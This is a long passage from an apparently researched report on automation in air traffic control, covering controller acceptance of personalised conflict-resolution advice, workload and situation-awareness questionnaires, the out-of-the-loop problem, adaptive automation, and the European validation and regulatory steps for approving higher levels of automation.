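If two aircraft at the same level and speed will cross at right angles, a controller could turn either one behind the other or turn both slightly. All of these options keep the aircraft apart, but controllers differ in which they prefer. Westin uses the term strategic conformance for the match between how a machine solves a problem and how the individual controller does. It covers both the solution and the reasoning behind it, although an observer can only infer the reasoning.

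Eurocontrol's CORA project had already tried to build a resolution tool around solutions that controllers use. But it drew on a group's answers, so it could not guarantee that a suggestion would match what a particular controller would have done. MUFASA, a SESAR project on which Westin's thesis builds, recorded controllers' own solutions and played them back as if they came from a machine, instead of building a resolution tool.

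Sixteen controllers from the Shannon centre in Ireland took part. Twelve worked in en-route control, three were finishing en-route training and one worked in a tower. They had 2.5 years of experience on average. In the first week they worked without advice through sixteen two-minute traffic scenarios, running at four times normal speed. The sixteen consisted of four scenarios, each shown in four rotations with renamed entry and exit points, so the controllers solved each planned conflict four times without knowing it. All the aircraft were at 29,000 feet and could change only heading or speed. When the controller selected an aircraft, a ring around it marked the headings that would lead to a conflict.

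The researchers spent two weeks turning the recordings into advice. In the last week the same controllers worked through the scenarios again with what they believed was an automated aid. It marked a solution on the ring, and they had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. Half of the advice was based on the controller's own earlier solution to that conflict, and half on a colleague's different but safe solution. The researchers told the controllers that the advice would always solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way. Afterwards the controllers reported that they hadn't recognised their own solutions.

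The controllers accepted 75.0% of the suggestions based on their own solutions (192 of 256) and 56.6% of those based on a colleague's (145 of 256). They also rated their agreement with suggestions based on their own solutions higher, and responded to them faster, in 4.9 seconds on average against 5.9. All three differences were statistically significant.

The match may not account for all of this. Suppose twelve of the sixteen controllers solve a conflict by turning one aircraft right, and the other four by slowing it down. When controllers are shown a colleague's different solution, the twelve see the speed reduction and the four see the right turn. The less popular solution therefore makes up most of the colleagues' advice, and if it is unpopular because it is worse, controllers will reject it more often whether or not it matches their own. Westin acknowledges that the geometry of the planned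 conflicts favoured some solutions over others. A tool that always suggested the most popular solution might have gained much of the same acceptance without using any data on the individual controller.

Traffic complexity affected acceptance as much as the match did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice in complex traffic and 57.0% in simple traffic. Westin suggests that under time pressure they may not have evaluated the advice fully. If so, a high acceptance rate partly reflects controllers being too busy to check, and acceptance will be highest when mistakes are hardest to correct.

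### Why consent and exception made no difference

MUFASA also tested automation on both sides of Bekier's tipping point. If the controller didn't answer the advice within 15 seconds, it lapsed in half of the runs (management by consent) and took effect in the other half (management by exception). MUFASA found no difference between the two and combined the results.

The experiment hardly tested level 3, so this result is only weak support for it. Controllers usually answered within five or six seconds and seldom let the time run out. They pressed the same two buttons in both conditions, so the computer almost never acted on its own. The difference between the levels would show up if a controller had several conflicts at once and couldn't answer every message in time. Westin questions whether levels of automation are useful for designing whole systems, but the result shows only that two levels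 can be nearly the same in practice if people always respond before the deadline.

### Rejecting their own solutions

The controllers rejected 64 of the 256 suggestions that were based on their own solutions. They might have been biased against machines, or against advice from anyone. They might also have been inconsistent, so that a solution they had chosen in the first week no longer seemed best to them in the last.

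Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015), in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, investigated these explanations with fourteen Swedish participants (five experienced controllers and nine trainees). They used a right-angle crossing because it has no obvious best solution, and again showed it to each participant four times.

Inconsistency was a likely cause. Seven of the fourteen controllers consistently sent the aircraft they were controlling behind the other one, four consistently sent it in front, and three did each twice. But few repeated the details, and only three consistently turned one particular aircraft to the right. A controller may therefore have a stable style and still dislike an exact copy of an earlier solution, because this time they would turn the other aircraft or turn in the other direction. Some of the "own" advice in MUFASA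 was an average of what the controller had done over the four repetitions rather than an exact copy.

Participants' accounts of their own habits were also unreliable. Seven of them had consistently put aircraft A behind aircraft B, whichever one they turned. When asked later how they would prefer to solve the conflict, nobody chose this order, and four chose the reverse. A designer who relied on interviews could build a personal assistant that contradicts what the controller does.

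To test for bias, the researchers told the five experienced controllers that some of the advice came from another controller and some from automation, although the solutions were the same. The controllers rated the advice labelled as human as slightly safer and closer to how they would have solved the conflict themselves, but they accepted 19 of the 20 suggestions, so the label could have had little effect on what they did. The nine trainees worked with different displays, and their results can be compared with those from Shannon.

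| Participants | Accepted: based on own solutions | Accepted: based on a colleague's |
|---|---|---|
| 16 controllers at Shannon | 192 of 256 (75.0%) | 145 of 256 (56.6%) |
| 9 Swedish trainees | 14 of 18 (77.8%) | 12 of 18 (66.7%) |

The difference among the trainees was only two suggestions and was not statistically significant. It may have been smaller than at Shannon because trainees have less settled habits, or because the popularity of certain solutions inflated the Shannon result. The right-angle crossing used with the trainees was chosen to avoid favouring any solution. With only 36 suggestions, the smaller difference could equally be due to chance.

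### Matching the advice or explaining it

Replays work in an experiment, but in a live sector the controller hasn't yet solved the conflict, so there is nothing to replay. A working tool would have to predict what the controller would do in new traffic. *Building Strategic Conformal Automation for Air Traffic Control Using Machine Learning* describes an attempt to do this by basing the automation on the operator's decisions instead of rules written in advance.

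MAHALO, a later SESAR project, combined machine learning with transparency, the degree to which a system shows the operator its internal processes. It varied both how closely the computer's advice matched the controller's way of working and how much the display showed about that advice. These are worth studying together because a computer can improve on what controllers do only if some of its solutions differ from theirs. An explanation should matter most in those cases, since a controller who gets the solution they already had in mind doesn't need one.

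The Swedish trainees had already used two displays. One showed safe and unsafe headings at the aircraft's current speed. The other showed them for all its possible speeds, as triangles from which the trainee could tell where the conflicting aircraft was. The trainees said the triangles made it easier to understand the reasoning behind a solution, but they accepted the same share of the advice with both displays. *Automation transparency and personalized decision support* (2016), which describes an experiment of the same design, also reports that trainees used the two displays differently and that matching the advice had no significant effect.

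This was a weak test of transparency because, as Westin and colleagues point out, the triangles gave a better view of the traffic but didn't necessarily explain why the computer had suggested one solution and not another. Machine learning makes such an explanation harder to give, because nobody has written down the rules the computer follows. A convincing explanation can also hide an error.

Matching also has drawbacks. Two controllers share a sector and hand it over at the end of a shift, so if each has an assistant matched to their own habits, the next controller takes over traffic arranged in an unfamiliar way. An assistant that copies a controller will also copy their mistakes. Westin thinks matching would be most useful when a new tool is introduced, and mainly for experts, whose ways of working are already settled.

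### What controllers would hand over

Recent projects have started from the tasks that controllers might be willing to delegate. *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management* (Lundberg, Klang and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop with a handful of Swedish air traffic control experts, two of whom had 25 and 35 years of experience. They tried out a simulated assistant called DEMA in two situations. In both, DEMA took a default action if the controller didn't answer in time.

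In the first situation, the assistant made contact from a neighbouring sector to coordinate a flight passing near the boundary. The participants considered this workable, but it showed them more detail about the other sector's traffic than they wanted.

In the second, the assistant offered to take over one flight and solve its conflicts with three others. The participants objected that the traffic can't be divided this way. Any of the other three flights could ask for a new route at any moment and upset the plan, and they didn't know how the assistant would react. They wanted to know what the assistant took into account and how flexible it was, but the display showed the details of the conflict, which they would already have known. They also worried about losing their skills if the assistant handled most situations and handed back the difficult ones. De Rooij's experiments at Delft also centre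 on finding flights that a computer can handle separately from the rest.

The participants then designed their own task for the assistant. A restricted area initially blocks the direct route for a flight from Norway to Poland. It may be half an hour before the flight can turn, and a busy controller may miss the moment. The assistant would watch the flight, report when the direct route was clear of restricted areas and open the tool that checks for conflicts. The controller would then spend about ten seconds checking the other traffic. The participants trusted the assistant to check for restricted areas but not for conflicts.

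Lundberg and colleagues suggest that this trust was in the existing tools the assistant would operate, not in the assistant itself. They also consider another explanation, that controllers are more cautious about safety tasks than about efficiency tasks. Both are guesses from one workshop, but researchers could test them by giving the assistant a safety task that uses a tool controllers already trust.

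SafeTeam's *Human-machine collaboration in en-route operations* (2025) describes a tool for supervisors, who decide how to divide a centre's airspace into sectors during the day. A sector with many flights may be easier to run than one with fewer if the flights' paths don't conflict. The tool, Sierra5, estimates how complex each sector will be under different arrangements, and the supervisor chooses between them. The "5" refers to its target level on the 1978 scale (management by consent), but in the project it only provides information, which is closer to level 2. Air traffic controllers helped validate both the complexity measure and the tool. Sierra5 takes away none of the conflict-solving that the controllers interviewed by Bekier and colleagues enjoyed, so there is less reason to expect resistance to it. For the same reason, it is a poor test of whether controllers would accept higher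 levels of automation.

EASA asked a broader group, aviation professionals from across Europe, about the ethics of AI in eight hypothetical scenarios. According to Airport Industry-News, their average acceptance was 4.4 out of 7, slightly above the middle of the scale. About two-thirds had reservations, and the respondents rejected one scenario outright. They were concerned about privacy, accountability, safety, the limits of AI's performance and, like the controllers in Sweden, losing skills. An average over eight scenarios and many professions can't show what controllers would accept in a sector. The rejection of one scenario is more informative because it suggests that respondents were judging the particular use rather than AI in general.

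### An obstacle to manage or a sign of poor design

If controllers resist a good tool out of habit, it makes sense to help them overcome the habit. Westin and colleagues suggest introducing an aid that at first imitates the controller. Once controllers trust and use it, the aid would gradually move towards better solutions, acting as a kind of trainer. This could work, but controllers would have accepted the aid because it imitated them, which is no evidence that its later advice will be good. In a thesis, Westin warns that such systems can raise trust and acceptance regardless of how well they perform. Kelly's guidelines for SHAPE were written to prevent trust that is unrelated to performance.

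Much of the resistance in these studies seems to stem from problems with the tools' design. URET's warnings came too late. Save found that arrival managers that gave exact speeds left controllers no room to adapt to the terrain. The Swedish assistant couldn't show what it would do if another aircraft changed its route. Engineers could work on all of these problems, which a campaign to improve controllers' attitudes would not have fixed.

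Controllers' objections aren't always right, though. The experienced Swedish controllers preferred advice labelled as human to the same advice labelled as automatic, so changing the solutions could not remove that preference. People also describe their own methods inaccurately, so a controller's stated reason for rejecting a tool may not be the real one.

Developers can learn more by comparing rejected advice with what controllers did instead. If the controller's solution needed fewer later clearances or left more room between aircraft, developers should change the tool. If the controller's solution was worse, the controller may need training or a better explanation. In MUFASA, all the advice solved the conflict, so many rejections may have reflected personal preference. A display that marks the safe options and lets controllers choose might therefore serve them better than one that picks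 a solution.

Accepted advice needs the same scrutiny. In the Swedish experiment in which controllers accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, two respondents said they had accepted advice they didn't agree with.

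## Workload, awareness and taking back control

Controllers can do their job worse with a tool even when they like it, use it and follow its advice. The tool may give them too much to do, or so little that they lose track of the traffic. Researchers study these problems as mental workload and situation awareness.

Mental workload is the effort and difficulty of a task relative to the mental capacity a person has available. Low (2004), in *A Tool for the Assessment of the Impact of Change*, uses Wickens's multiple resource theory, in which people have separate mental resources for things like hearing, seeing and judging space. Two tasks interfere most when they need the same resource. For example, a controller can listen to a pilot while watching the radar screen, but can hardly listen to two pilots at once.

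*The Development of Situation Awareness Measures in ATM Systems* (Jeannot, Kelly and Thompson, 2003) describes situation awareness as "knowing what is going on around you". Controllers call it "having the picture". The psychologist Mica Endsley divided it into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. For the climbing flight from the earlier sections, the controller has to see that another aircraft is descending, understand that it is heading for 34,000 feet, and foresee that the two would meet there.

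### Why removing tasks can add work

Automation can reduce workload, for example by combining several pieces of information so that the controller doesn't have to hold them all in memory. But Low also reviews research in which workload didn't fall even under full automation, because the kind of work changed. People had to enter data, correct errors, and manage and monitor the automation. They also had to think about the options it generated, and this could compete with their other tasks for the same mental resources.

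At level 2 of the Master Plan scale, for example, the computer proposes stopping the climb at 33,000 feet. The controller then has to work out why 33,000 feet is safe, which they would already know if they had thought of it themselves. If this takes as long as solving the conflict unaided, the tool saves no time. A control centre that measures workload by counting clearances would miss this work, because checking and watching don't produce any.

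Experiments have produced partly conflicting results on how much to automate. Endsley and Kiris found in 1995 that intermediate levels of automation, which kept people involved, could give better performance and lower workload than high levels. In 1999 Endsley and Kaber found the lowest workload ratings when person and computer decided jointly or the computer decided alone. The two results conflict on fully automated decisions but not on shared ones.

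### Scoring workload with AIM

SHAPE's workload questionnaire is called AIM, for Assessing the Impact on Mental Workload. After a simulation run, controllers rate the difficulty of certain tasks and the mental effort they required, each on a seven-point scale. A short series of questions leads them to the right part of the scale. They can rate the run by itself or compare it with the system they use at work. The comparison is for trials that don't include a baseline system, and it only works if the controllers know that baseline well.

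The original AIM has three versions. The longest, AIM-Q, has 46 tasks in nine groups, such as planning, decision-making, memory management and multitasking. AIM-Cog has a separate test for each group, so if a new tool affects planning, project staff can use only the planning test. AIM-Hi has a single item for each group. In the first trial, controllers needed 25 to 30 minutes for AIM-Q and later 15 to 20, while AIM-Hi eventually took about five.

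In AIM-Q, a group's score is the average of its ratings, calculated separately for effort and difficulty. If planning scores 3 for effort with one system and 6 with another, the second required more effort, but not necessarily twice as much. AIM-Q also sorts its tasks by how strongly they compete for mental resources. When ratings rise for the tasks that compete most, analysts infer that controllers have less spare capacity, which controllers don't rate directly.

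Low tested AIM in a pilot study that varied the traffic, the sector and the share of aircraft with data link, and recorded pupil size and heart activity. The table shows how many of the expected results appeared.

| Expected result | Found |
|---|---|
| Higher ratings with more traffic | 25 of 36 |
| Higher ratings in the harder sector | 4 of 4 |
| Different ratings with 95% and 50% data link aircraft | 9 of 16 |
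| Correlation with pupil size | 14 of 18 |
| Correlation with variability in heart rate | 6 of 18 |
| No correlation with heart rate itself, which mostly reflects physical effort | 15 of 18 |
| Predicted effects on spare capacity | 5 of 6 |

Low concludes that AIM has fairly good validity and recommends a larger study. The counts overlap, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. For instance, one of the 46 tasks counts towards both the multitasking and response resources scores, so a single high rating raises both. A small study can also easily find no significant correlation with heart rate even if one exists.

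When more aircraft had data link, controllers reported less difficulty and effort in the easier sector but more difficulty in the harder one. The effect of data link on workload may therefore depend on the sector. But the controllers had never used data link before and had only two training runs, which they considered too few. A harder sector leaves less time to learn an unfamiliar screen, so the extra difficulty might have disappeared with practice.

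### Asking about the picture, and about the team

SASHA, the SHAPE measure of situation awareness, has two forms. The first is a questionnaire with ten questions for controllers to answer after each run. In six of them, controllers report how often they:

- felt ahead of the traffic
- could plan their work as they wanted
- received a call from an aircraft that surprised them
- focused too much on one problem or area
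- forgot to transfer an aircraft to the next sector
- had trouble finding information

Three more questions cover whether the tool under test gave useful information, whether it improved understanding of the situation, and whether the controller paid too much attention to how it was working. Finally, controllers rate their overall awareness from "poor" to "very good".

The other form tests awareness during the run. About every five minutes, an experienced controller asks the participant a question, such as which aircraft needs to be transferred next or whether two flights will be in conflict if nobody acts. About a third of the questions concern the present, a third the near future and a third the information that the tools display. The experienced controller rates how important each question was, whether the answer was operationally accurate, and whether it came too slowly, in reasonable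 time or too quickly, which may indicate a lucky guess.

The SASHA form is based on an American method that measures exact response times. With that method, experts answered faster than people with intermediate skill, who answered faster than novices. Instructors at Eurocontrol's training institute objected that a slow answer might only mean the controller was busy with something more urgent, so SASHA uses three broad ratings instead.

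Jeannot and colleagues had not validated either form of SASHA in a real-time simulation when they published them. They scored both above nine existing measures, but on criteria, including cost and ease of use, that they had chosen and weighted for SHAPE. The comparison therefore shows that SASHA suited the project but doesn't establish that it measures awareness accurately. The controllers and instructors they consulted mostly liked it, although one instructor suspected that controllers would deny having been surprised.

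Both forms concern individuals, but a sector has two controllers, so SHAPE also produced the SHAPE Teamwork Questionnaire (STQ). Eurocontrol's *A Measure to Assess the Impact of Automation on Teamwork* (2004) presents the approach behind it as validated. SHAPE was interested in how automation changes each person's tasks and how they exchange information. For example, when the executive controller gives a clearance by voice, the colleague in the next seat can hear it, but they can't hear one sent by data link. AIM also covers team awareness, but the pilot study left out that score because its participants had almost no teamwork to do.

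After the 2007 revision, project staff could choose between short and long versions of some SHAPE questionnaires. Eurocontrol considers them suitable for operational trials as well as simulations. The figures in the table are for the 2004 version of AIM, so they don't establish how well the revised version works.

### Skills, age and recovery

SHAPE covered the remaining three factors in reports rather than questionnaires. For skills, Eurocontrol developed a framework to predict which mental processes a new system would affect, and tested it with a data link experiment. Trainers could use such predictions to identify which skills controllers would need, which would become obsolete and which might fade for lack of practice.

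The framework predicted that data link would affect most of the processes involved in decisions: predicting, forming a plan, selecting and evaluating. In the AIM pilot study, one of the two decision-making scores changed in each sector, with difficulty rising in the harder sector and effort falling in the easier one. The framework had correctly predicted that decision-making would be affected, but not whether controllers would find the work easier or harder.

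SHAPE surveyed controllers across Europe as part of its work on age, which aimed to support older controllers who had to change to new systems. Age is hard to separate from experience. Older controllers may have more habits to unlearn, but they have also had more practice at the manual work that all controllers must return to when a system fails.

Workload and awareness matter most when controllers have to recover from a failure. Automation prevents some human errors while it works, but when it fails, controllers have to find out what is wrong and limit the consequences, using skills they may not have used for years. A controller who joined after the automation was introduced may never have used them with live traffic. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as one of the ironies of automation that the people who get the least practice have to take over in the hardest cases.

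### Out of the loop

People who only monitor a system tend to notice its failures late and take over badly, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. In *State of the Art report*, a review for the SESAR project MINIMA, Berberian (2016) lists possible causes that include loss of vigilance, loss of manual skill and systems whose workings are hard to see. These causes can combine. A controller who rarely finds a fault checks less often, so the next fault goes unnoticed for longer. The controller then has less time to work out what the system was doing and is out of practice at doing the work by hand.

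Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman tested part of this with experienced controllers in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005). When a conflict-detection aid worked reliably, controllers performed better and had a lower workload. When it was imperfect, they detected a particular conflict better without it. The en-route experiment that Jamieson and Skraaning cite found no such harm after a return to manual control, so the problem may not appear in all conditions. Berberian considers the problem hard to quantify, except for the difficulties people have when they take over.

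MINIMA studied a future in which arriving aircraft follow paths fixed in advance in space and time. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, a person would still have to monitor the arrivals, because nobody can guarantee that the computer will solve every conflict or that every aircraft will keep to its path. MINIMA proposed measuring controllers' attention continuously and giving them tasks back when their attention dropped, even though a computer could do those tasks.

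Berberian considers brain activity, blood oxygen in the brain, eye measurements and heart rate variability the most promising signals. Heart rate variability is a little doubtful because it agreed poorly with controllers' own ratings in Low's pilot study, though they were rating workload rather than attention. Choosing which task to give back is also difficult. Handling one arrival may keep a controller alert without helping them notice trouble among the others.

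Another SESAR project, AUTOPACE, looked for a solution in training. It described how controllers might work in 2050, in normal and abnormal situations, and developed a psychological model of how people and automation interact. It then identified possible hazards and refined its training strategies accordingly. According to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the project suggested that controllers receive psychological as well as technical training. This seems sensible for people who will have to stay attentive during long quiet periods, but scenarios and a model can't show how much such training would help them take back control.

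### Who changes the level, and when

MINIMA's plan is an example of adaptive automation, in which the system changes how much it does. In adaptable automation, the person makes the change, as when a level 3 supervisor chooses which flights the computer will guide. This gives busy controllers the extra task of deciding when to ask for help. Adaptive automation spares them this decision, but the system has to detect correctly when they need help.

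IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, tested one way of making that judgement at Delft University of Technology. Their system counted the controller's decisions that created new conflicts, rather than measuring workload, because each of these decisions means more work a few minutes later. After one, two or three such decisions, depending on the test condition, the computer began to suggest headings for resolving conflicts. It carried out each suggestion unless the participant rejected it within 15 seconds. This support lasted 30 seconds at a time.

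The 18 participants were students and staff who knew the simulator, not professional controllers, and the researchers excluded two for poor performance. Each participant worked through the same 15-minute traffic scenario under all three conditions and once without the suggestions. The scenario ran at twice normal speed, with about eleven aircraft in the sector at once and nine planned conflicts. All the aircraft flew at 29,000 feet and could change only their heading.

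With the most sensitive trigger, support was active 24% of the time. Participants created about eight extra conflicts on average, significantly fewer than without the suggestions, and there were fewer short-term conflict alerts. A computer that handled all the traffic by itself created three extra conflicts. The only loss of separation in the experiment occurred with this trigger, after the participant rejected a suggestion.

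Total workload did not fall significantly. Participants reported slightly less mental demand with the more sensitive triggers, but more effort and frustration. IJtsma and colleagues conclude that more support reduced acceptance, although that difference was not statistically significant either. Participants accepted about 85% of the suggestions.

Participants sometimes put two aircraft on conflicting paths on purpose to solve a more urgent problem, intending to turn one of them again later. The computer treated this as a mistake and interrupted with a different plan, which frustrated them. IJtsma and colleagues conclude that adaptive decision support will remain problematic until computers can better infer people's intentions. They suggest helping controllers combine information instead and leaving the decisions to them.

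In *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg of Linköping University in Sweden start from the opposite case, in which the computer needs help. They describe a system that solves conflicts while the controller makes longer-term plans and coordinates with other sectors. In one example, two aircraft at the same level are on course to pass within 5 nautical miles of each other. The shortest solution is to turn one slightly right, but this would bring it closer to the next sector than the usual limit of 2.5 nautical miles. The computer has no authority to arrange an exception, and a left turn would take longer.

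The computer therefore consults the controller before reaching its own limit, in four steps. It detects that it needs help, decides whether, when and how to ask, receives the controller's answer and carries out the solution. The question should concern the choice the controller has to make, such as whether the flight may pass close to the boundary, without all the details of the conflict. The computer also monitors what the controller is doing so that it can ask at a convenient moment. The answer has to arrive while there is still time for the turn to work.

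This avoids suddenly returning a flight that the controller knows nothing about. However, Nylin and colleagues used a scripted traffic example to work out the timing, so the example doesn't show how quickly a controller would answer. Like level 4 of the Master Plan scale, the method also depends on the computer detecting its own limits.

### Six flights come back at once

Suppose eleven aircraft are in an upper sector. The controller handles five, and a level 4 system silently handles the other six. One of the six is the climbing flight, which the system has stopped at 33,000 feet until a descending aircraft is out of the way. A thunderstorm then grows across the main route, and crews start asking to fly around it. If storms are outside the system's scope, it reverts to level 3 or lower. In this example, it drops below level 3 and returns all six flights to the controller.

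Eleven aircraft make 55 pairs. The controller already knows the ten pairs among the five flights they were handling, which leaves 45 that may be new. Many are easy to rule out by altitude, but the controller still has to do it. A reasonable order of work would be:

1. Notice the request, and find out which flights are coming back and whether the computer will send any more clearances to them.
2. Find out why. If the cause is a storm, the aircraft's positions and altitudes are still reliable. If it is faulty data, they may not be.
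3. Find the pair that will lose separation first, and then any others that can't wait.
4. Check which clearances those aircraft have received and what the computer intended to do next.
5. Choose a simple solution for the most urgent pair, and check that it doesn't cause a conflict with a third aircraft or send anyone into the storm.
6. Send the clearance, and check that the crew has understood and is following it.
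7. Repeat this for the other urgent pairs, while the coordinating controller arranges changes with neighbouring sectors.
8. Deal with the computer's unfinished plans, such as the rest of the climb from 33,000 to 34,000 feet.

None of the experiments in this section timed a takeover like this, so any estimate has to be based on timings of smaller tasks. Controllers at Shannon took five or six seconds to answer a single suggestion about a conflict. The Swedish experts allowed about ten seconds for checking the traffic before one direct route. At ten seconds per returned flight, the controller would need a minute before solving anything. This estimate is optimistic, since those controllers were already following the traffic.

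A short-term conflict alert gives one or two minutes' warning, which would therefore be too little. Controllers also make more mistakes under this kind of pressure. IJtsma and colleagues cite a study in which half of the solutions controllers chose after such an alert led to further conflicts that also triggered alerts.

A more plausible minimum is five minutes before the first loss of separation, which IJtsma and colleagues give as a typical time for controllers to act on a conflict. Acting this early also makes conflicts easier to solve. At 450 knots, an aircraft that turns by 10 degrees moves about 6.5 nautical miles sideways in five minutes, but only 2.6 in two. Six flights with several conflicts among them would need more than five minutes, particularly if the controller was busy when the request came.

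The computer could reduce the problem by returning the flights one or two at a time, starting with those that need a decision soonest. It could also alert the controller earlier, because a storm is often visible well before it blocks a route. A crew's sudden technical problem gives no such warning, so the number of flights that a controller can take back at short notice should limit how many the system handles silently.

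### What questionnaires after a simulation miss

AIM and SASHA can show whether a normal shift with the new system is tiring or confusing, but they are much less suited to assessing a takeover. If an hour-long run has 55 quiet minutes and five overwhelming ones, a controller has to rate the effort of planning with one number for the whole hour, and a moderate rating could hide the five minutes that mattered. AIM's estimate of spare capacity has a similar weakness because it comes from the tasks that controllers did during the run, which didn't include a takeover if nothing failed.

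Controllers also can't report what they never noticed. A controller who missed a conflict that the computer also missed might sincerely report having been ahead of the traffic. SASHA's questions during the run would sometimes reveal the missed conflict, but asking about two aircraft also makes the controller look at them, which may prevent the lapse the researchers wanted to observe.

Simulations are usually too short for rare events to happen by chance, so researchers have to stage them. If a system handed several flights back to the controller simultaneously once every 1,000 hours, twenty one-hour runs would have about a 2% chance of including such an event. Controllers who have been through one staged failure will watch for the next, so only the first fairly tests how someone would respond after months of monitoring a reliable system, and even then they know they are in a trial.

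Recordings are more useful than ratings for studying surprise takeovers. They can show how long the controller took to look at the right aircraft and to send the first correct clearance, and how many new conflicts followed. They can't establish that failures are very rare. If twenty controllers each handled one surprise takeover safely, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

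## What makes a higher level permissible

Suppose a control centre has staged twenty surprise takeovers and its controllers handled all of them safely. The centre still has to decide whether to run the system with live traffic. Whether that would be permissible depends on which of four meanings of "permissible" is used.

A level of automation can be permissible in four senses. It can suit the task, meaning that the machine predicts the traffic well enough and its solutions fit the airspace. It can be workable for people, who must be able to do the job that remains, including taking over from the machine on rare occasions. It can be acceptable to controllers, meaning that they are willing to use it in live work. It can also be legally authorised, once the centre has met its legal duties and any authority that must approve the change has done so.

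A tool can meet some of these criteria and fail others. No law stopped control centres from displaying exact speeds for arriving aircraft, but controllers ignored the advice where terrain ruled it out. Controllers accepted the silent speed changes in ERASMUS, but this doesn't show that they would have noticed a faulty one.

The meanings of "permissible" also influence each other. According to *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers continuously assess how far they can trust their colleagues, institutions and tools. Approval from an authority they respect might therefore make them more willing to use a tool, while approval that seemed rushed might make them less willing.

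### Advice without a pass mark

The European frameworks set only weak conditions for moving up a level. Kelly's principles for SHAPE are optional, and the SHAPE questionnaires have no score below which a centre must keep its old system. The LOAT helps specialists choose a suitable level, but the SESAR Joint Undertaking reports that the project behind it made no direct contribution to deployment.

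The Master Plan comes closest to stating the conditions for a higher level of automation. SESAR 3 JU wants automation to handle situations at least as well as when a person is involved. It promises that controllers will help design the new systems from an early stage, that end users will test each system both alone and connected to others, and that operators will be able to interpret the AI.

These conditions are sensible, but they are commitments for a whole programme. "At least as well" could refer to safety, delay or fuel, in ordinary conditions or in a thunderstorm. The roadmap doesn't specify a test, or who would have to stop a centre that failed it. A centre at level 2 therefore can't use the Master Plan to determine whether it may move to level 3.

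### From an idea to a working prototype

More specific tests come from SESAR's process for developing new tools. Its projects have followed the European Operational Concept Validation Methodology, which divides development into numbered phases. In V1, a project defines the idea, the problem it should solve and its possible benefits. In V2, the project tests whether the idea is feasible, mostly with early prototypes and simulations. In V3, it connects a more complete prototype to the other systems controllers use and tests it under realistic conditions. In V4, manufacturers start turning the prototype into a product. Newer projects use technology readiness levels instead, with levels 2, 4 and 6 roughly matching the ends of V1, V2 and V3.

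In V1, the team might ask controllers whether they want a tool that would stop the climbing flight at 33,000 feet. In V2, the team could compare a version that lists several safe levels with one that proposes only the best. In V3, it would add the coordinating controller, data link delays, heavy traffic and failures to the tests.

The LOAT guidance is for V1 to V3, and the SESAR Joint Undertaking advises projects to apply it early, while they can still choose the level. But some of the most important evidence comes late. Testing the sudden return of six flights requires realistic traffic, a working data link and controllers who have practised with the tool. A project may not have all of these until V3, when its engineers have already built the tool around a particular level.

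### What the human performance assessment has to show

SESAR's human performance assessment runs through all three phases and has four steps. Project specialists first study the concept and how it would change controllers' work. They then identify the possible effects on people and decide what evidence the project needs. Next, they test for these effects with controllers and improve the design. Finally, they collect the results and conclude whether the concept is ready for the next phase.

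The project has to support four claims:

- people's roles suit human abilities and limits
- the technical system supports people in their tasks
- the team's structure and communication work
- the project has dealt with the transition, including training, staffing and acceptance

The assessment therefore covers whether a level is workable and whether controllers accept it. Other assessments cover safety, costs and benefits.

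A poor trust or workload result can stop a project, but not automatically. Each project sets its own success criteria, such as a workload no higher than with the current system. The SESAR partnership reviews the evidence at the end of a phase, and the project may then have to change the design, repeat the tests or give up. A project that has partly met a criterion may also report this, recommend further work and continue.

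An automatic stop when trust is low would sometimes be wrong, because the cause can be a faulty simulation, as in FRAP5, rather than a bad tool. But the flexible approach also has a weakness, because the people who want the project to succeed choose the criteria and write the first account of the results.

If controllers can't work with one version of a tool at all, as in the exercise Amato and colleagues described, that is a good reason to drop that version, whatever its trust scores are.

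In a well-known case in the United States, controllers' objections changed the design of STARS, a new system of screens and computers for the airspace around airports. When controllers tried it out in 1997, they found that windows could cover aircraft on the screen and that menus had replaced the knobs they were used to. The Federal Aviation Administration agreed to changes with the controllers' union, and the redesign contributed to years of delay and large extra costs. The changes concerned the display rather than the level of automation, but the case shows how expensive it is to discover such problems after ordering a system.

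### Getting approval for live traffic

Before a control centre can use a tool that has passed V3, it still has to follow Regulation (EU) 2017/373, which covers changes to its "functional system", meaning its people, procedures and equipment together. A new screen and a new division of work between controllers and computers both count as such changes.

The organisation that runs the centre first notifies its supervising authority. It then carries out a safety assessment, in which it:

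1. defines what will change and what the change will affect
2. identifies the hazards, such as a clearance that the computer sends on the basis of a wrong altitude
3. sets safety criteria
4. analyses the risks and compares them with the criteria
5. decides how to monitor safety once the change is in use

The result must be a documented argument that the change will meet the safety criteria and continue to meet them. The criteria can be a numerical level of risk, a recognised standard, or the safety of the present system or a similar one.

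The authority reviews only some arguments, choosing them by how severe the consequences could be and how likely the argument is to be complex or unfamiliar to the organisation. If it reviews the argument, the centre can't put the change into service without the authority's approval. Otherwise, the centre can go ahead once it has completed its own procedures. A computer that sends clearances by itself would be unfamiliar and potentially dangerous, so a review seems almost certain.

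Comparing the new system with the present one is hard because serious events are rare. Suppose one flight in 100,000 now has a serious loss of separation. To show with 95% confidence that the rate with the tool is no higher, a centre would need about 300,000 flights without such a loss. At 500 flights a day, that would take about 600 days.

Running the tool in shadow mode would provide some of this evidence without risk. But the traffic still follows the controllers' decisions, so nobody finds out where the computer's clearances would have led. Shadow mode also can't show how well controllers supervise a computer whose clearances take effect. The safety argument therefore has to rely partly on how engineers designed and checked the software.

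The equipment has to meet separate rules. EASA's *NPA 2025-06* (2025) concerns two regulations from 2023, one on certifying or declaring air traffic equipment and the other on approving the organisations that design or produce it. Equipment that controllers use to separate aircraft needs a certificate from EASA. The centre still needs its own safety assessment, because a certified tool may be unsuitable for a particular sector or for the way its controllers work.

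### EASA's levels of AI

All these rules apply whether or not a tool uses AI. EASA is preparing additional rules for AI and grades AI systems by the role left to the human.

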